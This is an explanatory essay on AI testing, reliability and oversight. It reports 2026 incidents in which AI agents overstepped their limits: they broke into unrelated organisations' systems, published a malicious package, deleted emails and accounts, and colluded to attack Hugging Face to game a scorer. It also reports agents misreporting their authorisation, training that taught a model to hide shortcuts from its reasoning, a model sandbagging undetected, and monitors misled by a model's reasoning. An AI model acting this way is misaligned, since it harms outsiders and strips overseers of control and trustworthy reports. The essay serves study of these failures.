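Replaying conversations finds only failures that the sampled messages trigger. Very rare failures will usually be missing, and so will failures that develop over several turns, because the new model writes only one reply. The main study also left out business customers, conversations with attached files and the Codex coding agent, so its forecasts apply best to ordinary ChatGPT users.

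A grader or an audit also has to be able to notice the problem in the replies. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that their automated audit would have caught it before release, but this is only one success, and the behaviour was fairly common. A replay of GPT-4o's conversations would probably have contained a lot of flattery, but OpenAI would still have had to recognise it as a problem.

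Larger samples would help with rare failures, but not with uses that the old model could not support. People stop asking a model to do work it always fails at. If a new model is the first that can run a laboratory for a week, conversations with the old model will contain few realistic requests to do so, and such requests may begin soon after the new model's release. OpenAI recommends using the most recent conversations to keep up with changing habits, but those conversations were also with the old model. The Good-Turing estimate doesn't solve this either, because it assumes that the next case comes from the same source as the cases already collected.

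## What happens when a system meets a situation nobody foresaw?

A system in use will eventually meet a situation that its tests did not cover, and its instructions will probably not cover it either. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, explained why in 1980 with the example of crossing a river in a rowing boat. The person needs oars, the oars must be sound and fit the boat, and someone can always add another condition. Nobody can list all the conditions on which an action's success depends, a difficulty McCarthy called the qualification problem.

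Office work has the same difficulty. Suppose a manager tells an agent to email a March invoice to every customer on a list. One customer is suing the company, and the company's lawyers have left a note on the account asking staff not to write to that customer directly. The manager did not think to make an exception for this. Even a manager who did would probably have missed others, such as a customer who died in February or one whose old email address now belongs to a stranger.

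McCarthy's answer was to replace the endless list with an assumption that everything is normal. Let *C*(*s*) mean that the few stated conditions hold in situation *s*, and *Ab*(*s*) that something about *s* is abnormal. The rule is then

if *C*(*s*) and not *Ab*(*s*), the action works in *s*.

The reasoner takes *Ab*(*s*) to be false unless it knows something that implies otherwise. People reason in much the same way and could hardly act if they didn't. But the rule is safe only if the reasoner recognises an abnormal situation and then acts differently. The agent sending invoices might never notice the lawyers' note. It might notice the note but take it for a leftover from an old dispute. Or it might understand the note and send the invoice anyway, because the manager said "every customer". Clearer information would help in the first two cases but not in the third.

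### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

All of these failures appear in four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026. In each, a Claude model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a target machine in a fictional scenario and find a hidden piece of text. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the test machines, which an outside company had built, connected to the internet. Through that connection, the models entered systems belonging to organisations unrelated to the exercise. Their instructions did not specify which systems were off limits, and they ran without the filters that Anthropic adds to its public products, as is usual in such tests.

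Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) investigates how the models understood their situations. One of its most informative methods is resampling, in which researchers cut the record of an incident at a chosen point, change the evidence the model sees, and let it continue many times. If a model's view of its situation drives its behavior, changing the evidence should change what it does.

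An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 came closest to not noticing that it had reached a system outside the exercise. It accidentally made its target unreachable, saw that the exercise had become impossible and tried to quit. The quit command didn't work because of another configuration error, and the model tried it seven more times during the run. It also found an outside organisation's machine, gained control of it and read one person's private information. The model treated its targets as part of the exercise in 87% of the passages of its written reasoning, and raised the possibility that they belonged to someone unconnected in only 1%. Anthropic has studied this incident less closely than the other three.

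Claude Mythos 5 saw signs that it was on the real internet but dismissed them. It had decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. When it ran into the site's defences, it wrote that they seemed like the real internet, and then that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not acceptable. In the same passage it wrote that it was fairly confident it was in a simulation, and it went ahead. It eventually published the package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

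The model could read the evidence correctly. When Anthropic showed the results of its actions, one at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5, the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model's output clearly identified the systems as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. The model also became less likely to acknowledge possible harm. When researchers paused the record shortly after it had committed to the upload and asked whether it might be affecting real systems, it acknowledged in up to 88% of its answers that it might be. By the time it published the package, it acknowledged this in almost none.

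Misreading cannot be the whole explanation, however. Just as Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, the researchers added signs that the environment was real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped the original upload every time. Even then, the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of reruns.

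An unreleased research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5, investigated more seriously whether the internet it could reach was real, but still got the answer wrong. Its target had shut down automatically after 24 hours. While looking for it, the model ran a series of tests and concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the entire internet. It judged that 31% of its evidence pointed to a real network, whereas a separate copy of the model, shown the same evidence piece by piece, judged that 66% did. The original model then broke into an unrelated company's system, and stopped when it later recognised that the company was real.

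That stop was probably lucky. When Anthropic reran the record from the same moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. If its decisions were closely linked, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

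After some 1,800 unsuccessful actions against its intended target, a fictional company, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name. It wrote that the website and its users were real, but still downloaded user records and deleted an account. When asked about this at various points, it said in 89% of its answers that the company was real and in 75% that it had authorisation. When researchers asked who had granted the authorisation, it conceded every time that it had none.

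| Change to the record | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 acted against the real company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing an established business | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access is not permitted | 23%, almost all of it only reading |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

More proof that the company was real made no difference, because the model already treated it as real. The model was wrong about what it was permitted to do, and it almost never checked that assumption until someone asked.

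### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), was more reassuring. It described the events as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. The models' written reasoning had referred to the real internet as a simulation, and the company accepted that reasoning as genuine. Anthropic also took some comfort from the newest model involved, a research model, which had stopped once it recognised that its target was real.

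By September, Anthropic had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. In the reruns, Mythos 5 had acted much the same whether or not it acknowledged that its target might be real. The reruns also suggested that the research model's decision to stop was an exception. The company now describes two faults in its models: biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task when this could cause harm.

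Neither fault was new. In an earlier business test, Claude Fable 5 had found reasons to fix prices after describing the practice as unethical. But Anthropic had no warning from its tests before release of anything this severe. Those tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that combined mixed signs of simulation and reality with a task that had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since added one and expects that other gaps remain. It is very likely right, because a test environment with only 20 features that can each be present or absent has 190 pairs of features and more than a million complete combinations.

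METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed to investigate all four incidents over an initial eight weeks. It does not appear to have published its findings yet.

Anthropic also built simulated versions of the situation to see how other models would behave. In the capture-the-flag version, a model could solve the task only by going outside the stated limits, and the researchers counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into an outsider's system or deceiving a person. Another set of tasks, drawn from ordinary programming work, could be finished only by probing or breaking out of the sandbox, the closed environment the model ran in.

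| Model | Severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag version | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The later Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 in both versions. But in the capture-the-flag version they did no better than Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company, so a rate of about 30% is not very reassuring.

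Anthropic advises against reading much into the exact figures or the order of the models. The program running the simulation pushed the models toward bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. The results also don't show how Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 would behave on the real internet, because both took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was fake.

### Agents that knew, and an agent that could not

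In July 2026, agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the attack grew out of a set of hacking exercises. Some exercises were accidentally impossible because the weakness the agents were supposed to use did not let anyone in. The agents were meant to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. They were mainly looking for clues to how OpenAI's software scored the exercises, so they could get a pass they had not earned.

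METR found that these agents realised the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had not implemented any such check, so they could have cheated successfully without attacking Hugging Face.

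The OpenClaw email incident, which Sheth and colleagues relayed, was a different kind of failure. Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, asked the agent to suggest emails to archive or delete and told it not to act until she agreed. TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox. When she connected it to her main inbox, it deleted more than 200 emails. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

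Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, explains that the real inbox was too large for the safeguards that had worked on the small one. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, Yue said that the agent lost her instruction during compaction, the condensing of its working record. Few people would think to list "the agent still has my instructions" as a condition for tidying an inbox. The agent had little chance of noticing a problem, because only the missing instruction required it to wait.

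A model can also become less likely to follow an instruction that is still in its context. In one experiment, Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in bounds. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in 40% when three of its own turns came after the reminder. An agent on a long run takes many more than three turns, and it can drift from its user's request during them.

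### Were these failures of containment or of conduct?

One view is that ordinary engineering would have prevented the Anthropic incidents and that the models' reasoning is a side issue. Somebody should have checked that the test machines were offline, stated which systems were in scope, made sure the exercises had solutions and monitored the runs live. Anthropic accepts most of this and believes the incidents would not have occurred if the machines had been isolated as intended. It also found that the cyber filters on its public products would have blocked the three incidents it examined in depth. Supporters of this view can add that the models acted on false information from their testers, who told them to attack something and said they were offline.

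One argument that the models should have behaved well anyway is that containment can be deliberately left out or can fail. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model also took a series of unauthorised actions there. OpenAI's agents broke out of a sealed environment through a previously unknown flaw. An agent that manages email or repairs a website needs access to real systems to be useful.

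The two kinds of protection can also fail for the same reason. Anthropic tried one of its monitors, a language model that reviews records after the event, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning convinced it that the environment was simulated. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. The biased reasoning that misled the model would also have caused the monitor to miss nearly all the actions it otherwise flagged.

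Better containment would have prevented these particular break-ins, and for tests it is the quicker and more dependable remedy. But it depends on engineers completing the list of things to contain and check, and the qualification problem applies to that list too. The list already included "the machines are offline," which everyone involved mistakenly believed. When agents work in the world, some of the protection has to come from how the agents themselves behave.

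One of Anthropic's new rules for its testing partners is that they should phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". An instruction still applies when the situation is not what its author expected, whereas a claim that turns out to be false is useless and may mislead the model about everything it sees afterwards.

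### Stopping, asking and choosing what can be undone

An agent does not need to work out exactly what is going on in order to respond well. Suppose it gives a probability *q* to the possibility that its next step will harm somebody real. If the step is worth *B* when it harms nobody and costs *H* when it does, taking it makes sense only if

(1 − *q*)*B* > *qH*.

In one exchange, Anthropic asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that its target was real and not part of a simulation, and it answered 5%. By that estimate, it should have continued only if the harm of a real attack was less than 19 times the benefit of solving a simulated exercise. Solving an exercise has very little benefit and attacking strangers is seriously harmful, so the model should have stopped even though it thought a simulation far more likely. When the researchers asked why it was continuing, it called the 5% a lazy hedge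 and lowered it to 1% or 2%, or less. Across all such exchanges, it responded by claiming complete certainty 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions 7% of the time.

Stopping is the simplest response, provided that the agent has a way to do it. Anthropic reran the research model from different points in its record, with an added instruction that it could end the task without penalty if a fault had made the task impossible. From the point where it discovered that its target was gone, it quit within four turns every time. From the later point where it was debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time. The option to quit therefore seems to work best before the agent has put much effort into getting around the obstacle. But stopping partway through a job can also do damage, as the example of the half-moved customer records showed.

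Asking avoids some of that damage but takes up people's time. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and an agent catches it but also raises a false alarm on 2% of the rest. Its user will get about 20 needless questions for every useful one, and may well start approving actions without reading the questions. In tests and overnight jobs there may be nobody to ask. The third option is to prefer steps that can be undone, such as moving email to a folder instead of deleting it. This lets work continue, but the agent has to judge correctly what is reversible. Reading a company's database, for example, leaves it intact but can expose users' private data, which nobody can undo. When Opus 4.7 saw the notice forbidding access, it usually left the real company alone, but in about a fifth of reruns it still read pages or data there.

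While training Mythos 5, Anthropic had a few early exercises that taught a model to respect limits. In a typical exercise, developers added a legitimate obstacle that made an ordinary task impossible, then rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Weak evidence suggested that these exercises made the model lazy. Anthropic trained one version with the exercises and another without, and also penalised the second version for asking unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and its safety results were only slightly worse, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake.

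Some evidence suggests that the training works. Anthropic took a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 and continued its training with a wider range of these exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 means the most biased reasoning, the copy averaged 2.8 after the extra exercises, compared with 5.2 before them and 4.1 for the released model. Training can also have the opposite effect. The company deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 on flawed tasks that rewarded cheating, and in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, that version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of eight production models did so.

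All of these results come from Anthropic's own simulations, mostly graded by other language models. The company also wrote the scenarios after it knew what had gone wrong, so the results are weaker evidence of how a model would behave in a situation that is new to its developers too. The newest models behaved unevenly in reruns of the real incidents. Opus 5 declined every time to go ahead from the point where Mythos 5 committed to its upload. But from the point where the research model began attacking its neighbours, Opus 5 almost always continued the attack, while Mythos 5.1 held back about three times in four. Reruns are an imperfect guide to what a model would do from the start, because they place it partway through actions it did not choose. Even so, the contrast between Opus 5's two results suggests that it learned to stop in some circumstances without acquiring a general habit of stopping.

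## Does written reasoning make a system easier to predict?

Investigators could reconstruct the 2026 break-ins largely because the models had written down their reasoning before acting. Someone who reads this reasoning while an agent is working may learn its plan in time to stop it. But written reasoning also adds steps between a request and an action. A model writes its reasoning in short pieces of text, choosing each piece partly at random, and every piece influences the ones that follow. If a model faces 20 choices between two reasonable options, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible routes through the task. Many of them lead to the same answer, so the danger depends on how often the model takes a route that leads to a different one.

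### Consistent mistakes and scattered mistakes

Statisticians divide error into bias, the part that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance, the part that changes:

average squared error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the right answer to a question is 100. Model A always answers 110, so its bias is 10, its variance is zero and its mean squared error is 100. Model B answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half. Its average is correct, so it has no bias, but its variance is 100 and its mean squared error is the same as A's. Anyone who has seen one of A's answers can predict the next, but nobody can reliably predict B's. Averaging many answers would remove B's error but not A's.

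Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this division to ask how very capable systems will fail. A system that pursues the wrong goal should make consistent mistakes, while one that is a "hot mess" should make mistakes that serve no goal at all. Their measure, incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance:

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance),

with the top and bottom each added up over all the questions in a test. Model A scores 0 and model B scores 1.

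The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models in several sizes. The tasks included multiple-choice questions, software repairs and questions about risky AI behaviour. Each model usually attempted each task at least 30 times. For multiple-choice questions, they measured bias by comparing the model's average probabilities with the correct answer, and variance by comparing individual attempts with that average. For software, they recorded which of the project's tests each repair passed.

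### What happens as reasoning gets longer

In every setting, the models' errors varied more on questions that took more reasoning or more actions. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time.

Harder questions take longer, so difficulty might explain why longer reasoning is more incoherent. Hägele and colleagues therefore split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half was substantially more incoherent, though about equally accurate. This comparison removes differences between questions, but it doesn't show that length causes incoherence. A model may write more because its reasoning has already gone wrong. Another result gives this explanation some support. When the researchers gave the models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy rose, and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

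Researchers found in 2025 that long reasoning can also make answers less accurate. Aryo Gema and colleagues gave models simple counting problems padded with irrelevant numbers, and some models became more distracted the longer they reasoned. Michael Hassid and colleagues compared several attempts at the same question and found that the shortest was up to 34.5% more accurate than the longest. An observer who sees unusually long reasoning on a familiar kind of task therefore has a reason to check the result, even without knowing the cause.

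Making models larger does not reliably solve the problem. The bigger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions but tended to become more scattered on the hardest ones, though this trend was noisy. In an artificial experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, they improved faster at heading for the right point than at staying on course.

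Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their careful measurements support this conclusion less strongly than they seem to, partly because incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. That share can rise even when the model's answers vary less. For example, if squared bias falls from 60 to 5 and variance from 40 to 15, incoherence rises from 40% to 75%.

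The measure also treats rare misbehaviour as incoherent almost by definition. Suppose a model should never attack an outsider but does so in a share *p* of its runs. Scoring an attack as 1 and restraint as 0, the squared bias is *p*² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). The total error is *p*, and the incoherence is

*p*(1 − *p*) / *p* = 1 − *p*.

A model that sabotages one run in 1,000 would score 99.9%, even if it planned the sabotage skilfully and for a purpose. Variation between runs is therefore weak evidence of whether a model is pursuing a goal within one of them. Some failures in 2026 were also common to many agents. For example, nearly all the OpenAI agents active at the time joined the attack on Hugging Face.

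Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks had clear targets and that, as far as they could tell, training had not rewarded the wrong thing. When developers do reward the wrong thing, the researchers expect consistent error to dominate as models improve. Such cases are common in open-ended work, and include the coding system that learned to pass its tests without solving the problems.

### Do small errors add up?

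A simple calculation suggests that long tasks should be nearly hopeless. If an agent gets each step right with probability 0.99, and the steps are independent, its chance of getting 100 steps right is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

Over 1,000 steps, the chance of finishing without a mistake falls to about one in 23,000. To finish 100 steps correctly 90% of the time, the agent could average only about one mistake per 950 steps.

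Real agents do much better than this because they can correct themselves. A programming agent runs its code, reads the error message and tries again. If an agent notices and repairs a share *r* of its mistakes before they do any damage, its chance of success over *n* steps becomes

(1 − 0.01(1 − *r*))ⁿ.

If a system catches and corrects 90% of its mistakes (*r* = 0.9), its chance of completing 100 steps with no uncorrected mistake rises from 37% to 90%, the same improvement as making a tenth as many mistakes.

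Mistakes also aren't independent. In an extreme case, an agent might get every step right in 99 tasks and every step wrong in the hundredth. It would be 99% reliable per step, but it would also complete 99% of its tasks. Clustering can also defeat self-correction, because an agent that has misunderstood its situation may interpret every later sign in light of that mistake, as happened with the models that mistook the real internet for a simulation.

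Another way to correct errors is to repeat the work. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each question in a science test and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in proportion to the size of the group, but the bias stayed the same. A second copy of the same model doesn't protect against consistent mistakes, just as the second pump in the earlier example doesn't help when a flood disables both.

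Averaging also requires repeated attempts. A company can ask a model for 32 estimates of a repair bill and take the middle one, but it can't average 32 emails it has already sent. Agents usually get one attempt at actions that affect other people, and that attempt may differ from those in the tests. In Anthropic's reruns, Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in most runs but not all, so a tester who ran that case once could easily have approved the model.

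### What a reader can learn

Reading the reasoning can help with this problem because it shows which route a particular run is taking. It is likely to be most informative when the task is hard. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that a model can do only a limited amount of calculation in one step, so it solves a complex problem by writing down intermediate results and reading them back as input, much as a person does with long division. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites earlier work showing that on sufficiently difficult tasks the written text becomes a necessary part of the calculation. A model that needs to write out a complicated plan to carry it out will have trouble hiding that plan.

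*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) calls monitoring a model's written reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety. Researchers from many organisations, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, wrote the paper. Monitorability is how well an observer can identify something about a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. The observer is usually another language model, because there is too much text for people to read.

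In one training run at OpenAI, GPT-4o monitored a more advanced model by reading its reasoning, and was very effective at catching cheating. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a later study by OpenAI researchers, found that monitors did better when they could read the reasoning than when they saw only the actions. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. So although longer reasoning tends to come with scattered errors, it also gives the reader more evidence.

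The researchers scored monitorability by multiplying the share of bad runs that the monitor caught by the share of good runs that it cleared. A monitor that catches 90% of bad runs and clears 99% of good ones gets a high score, 0.89. But if only one run in 10,000 is bad, that monitor will raise about nine correct alarms and 1,000 false ones in 100,000 runs.

A model's written reasoning can also leave out what influenced its answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured this in 2025 by adding hints to questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. Among the cases where a model used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in 39%. Following a hint is simple enough that these models did not need to write about it. A complicated plan would probably leave more trace in the reasoning.

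When models omit hints this often, the absence of a hint from the written reasoning is only weak evidence that the model didn't use it. Suppose a model uses hints half the time and mentions a quarter of those it uses. If its reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the chance that it used the hint falls only from 50% to 43%. But an open statement such as "let's hack" is strong evidence of what the model is about to do.

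*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways monitoring can fail. The reasoning may omit the information needed to predict the behaviour, express it in a form nobody can understand, or state it clearly to a monitor that still reaches the wrong conclusion. Chen's experiment is an example of omission. The Anthropic monitor failed in the third way when it accepted Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation.

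### How Google trained a model to mention less

In October 2026 Google disclosed that, while training a model, it had accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking (taking shortcuts) to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates the effect using a small training run that was not part of any production model.

Cheng (2026) quotes the main results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, so a developer who looked only at those words would have thought the penalty was working. But features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

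If those features increased in proportion to the shortcuts, every 100 shortcuts at the start would have become about 126 by the end. The number left unmentioned would have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46.

The model did not need to intend to deceive, because training strengthens whatever earns a better score. A model that keeps taking a shortcut but stops mentioning it avoids the penalty and keeps the points it would lose by giving up the shortcut. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning shortcuts in the penalized run.

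*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. *The Most Forbidden Technique* (thezvi) had already warned against doing so. It describes OpenAI's earlier finding that models under enough pressure of this kind learn to hide their intentions, and recommends training only on a model's final output. Organisations can break this rule by accident, as OpenAI did when it graded the reasoning of several models. OpenAI could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, but it found no clear loss of monitorability, so a small amount of this pressure may do little harm.

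### Newer models are harder to read

Monitorability can also decline without any such mistake. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reported that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling its own reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and sometimes its sabotage also went undetected. OpenAI saw no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, so it thinks the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

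The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that Astra scored significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. Shorter reasoning therefore can't explain the whole decline.

Astra also did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's alignment tests, receiving about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour across more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks. The improvement is probably real, but if the monitors rely partly on written reasoning, a model that writes down less of its reasoning will receive fewer flags for the same conduct. OpenAI later amended the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to warn readers to weigh the absence of observed failures against the limits of its monitoring.

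Some of the concern about Astra came from reports about its design. According to Hashim, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used a new architecture that could make the model's reasoning harder to monitor. Other coverage identified the technique as recurrent depth, in which a model passes its internal results through the same layers repeatedly before writing anything, so it can do more of its work where nobody can read it. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, said that if the report was true, it might be the worst development for AI safety so far. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company was committed to keeping its models' reasoning interpretable (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*). Pachocki had co-written the 2025 paper with Korbak, which asked developers to measure and report monitorability (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without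 showing its work*).

Two months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gave evidence that the problem extends beyond one design. It studied how well models can solve problems without writing anything down and how well they can control what they write. Models were better at unwritten reasoning when they predicted text better or had some changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could improve their control over what they write. Neither ability is a direct measure of monitorability, but OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

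Developers may not notice such changes at the time. Cheng notes that Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro can control its reasoning better than any current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released the model because the test did not yet exist.

### Can anyone read what a system is trying to do?

Bostrom and Yudkowsky wanted engineers to verify a system's aims, and written reasoning seems like the most direct place to find them. Researchers can check that reasoning against the model's internal workings through interpretability, the study of those workings. The earlier findings about misaligned answers and awareness of being tested came from this field.

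The most encouraging evidence comes from a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective of exploiting known flaws in the systems that score answers during training, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. A dishonest model would have to keep its aim out of its words, internal activity and actions all at once, which is much harder than fooling one monitor.

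Developers may also be able to reverse the decline in monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that training models for monitorability made their behaviour easier to predict from their reasoning, including in models whose monitorability had already declined. The paper does not establish how well these gains survive further training or deliberate attempts at evasion.

For now, the case against relying on these methods is stronger. The teams in Anthropic's experiment knew there was something to find, and the organisers could tell them whether they had found it. An inspector of a new commercial model has neither advantage. A feature that tracks one known kind of bad behaviour doesn't reveal a kind that nobody has thought to look for, and the model may not have settled aims. Even an accurate reading might not hold for the next run, because a model can proceed differently from the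 same starting point.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) concluded that significant advances are needed before developers can base a robust safety argument on reading a model's reasoning. Among other requirements, they would have to establish which dangerous things the model can do without writing anything down. Astra's results have made that harder. OpenAI now calls for ways to audit models that go beyond their written reasoning.

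A monitor that reads an agent's plan and stops it from deleting a database can still be very useful to an operator, who needs only to recognise one bad plan before the agent acts on it. But an inspector who approves the agent in advance needs to know that it won't form such a plan in any situation it will meet, and reading its past reasoning can't establish that.

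## Can safety be proved instead of tested?

A proof about a program covers every input that its assumptions allow, including inputs nobody has thought of. An inspector who has to approve an agent in advance would like that coverage. Programmers have written such proofs for decades, and AI systems now write them too, but somebody first has to state exactly what to prove.

### What a proof covers

Take a routine that sorts numbers into ascending order. Its specification is short. For every finite list *L*, the routine returns a list *R* such that

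1. no number in *R* is smaller than the one before it, and
2. *R* contains the same numbers as *L*, each the same number of times.

Both clauses are necessary. Without the second, a routine that always returned an empty list would pass.

Suppose a sorting routine takes numbers one at a time and inserts each into its place among those it has already sorted. It starts with an empty list, which is in order. If the list so far is in order, putting the next number just before the first larger one, or at the end if none is larger, keeps the list in order and loses nothing. The list is therefore in order and complete after every insertion, however long it gets. No tester could establish this by running the routine, because there are more than 10¹⁹² possible lists of just ten 64-bit numbers.

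The proof assumes that the computer can compare any two numbers. Most programming languages have a special value, "not a number", for results such as zero divided by zero. This value is neither smaller nor larger than anything else, so the proof no longer applies if one gets into the list. The proof also assumes that the processor and the software that translates the code work correctly. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (Yampolskiy, 2016) repeats the computer scientist Donald Knuth's warning about some of his own code: "I have only proved it correct, not tried it."

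### A specification for an email agent

Suppose a user tells an agent to "manage my email without harming anyone". The matching specification would require the agent to manage the email and harm nobody, for every inbox and every message that might arrive. An agent that does nothing comes close to meeting the requirement to harm nobody, much as the empty list met the first clause of the sorting specification. So the specification also has to define managing. The user could require an answer to every message that needs one, but then somebody must define which messages those are.

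Harm is harder to define. The user might start by banning particular actions, such as deleting a message without approval. A program can check that rule, and a proof could show that the agent follows it for every possible inbox, but the agent could still send somebody an insult.

Whether a message breaks a rule about content, such as never giving confidential information to outsiders, depends on facts that may not be in the mailbox. "I'll be at the clinic on Tuesday" is harmless if the writer repairs the clinic's computers, but otherwise it may reveal an illness.

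The user might then define harm by its results and require that nobody ends up worse off than if the agent had done nothing. This would forbid the agent from rejecting a job applicant who would otherwise have kept hoping for an interview. It would also allow the agent to ignore a message from someone in danger, because ignoring it counts as doing nothing. To check the rule, a verifier would have to predict what people will do after reading their email.

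Language models can translate rules from plain language into formal logic. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that such translations are usually well formed but often wrong in meaning, so a proof based on one may give false assurance. In the earlier example of the March invoices, a model might translate "don't write to customers who are suing us" as "skip accounts marked *disputed*". The lawyers had left their warning in a note, so an agent could provably obey the formal rule and still email the customer.

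### Rice's theorem

Even with a perfect specification, programs must still be checked against it. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

1. Suppose a program *H* always answers the question correctly.
2. Write a program *G* that takes the text of any program and asks *H* whether that program would halt if someone gave it its own text as input. If *H* answers yes, *G* runs forever. If *H* answers no, *G* stops.
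3. Run *G* on its own text. If *H* answers that *G* will halt, *G* runs forever, and if *H* answers that it will run forever, *G* halts. *H* is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

In 1953 Henry Rice extended this result to program behaviour in general. Rice's theorem covers any property that depends only on what a program does, and that some programs have and others lack. It states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has that property.

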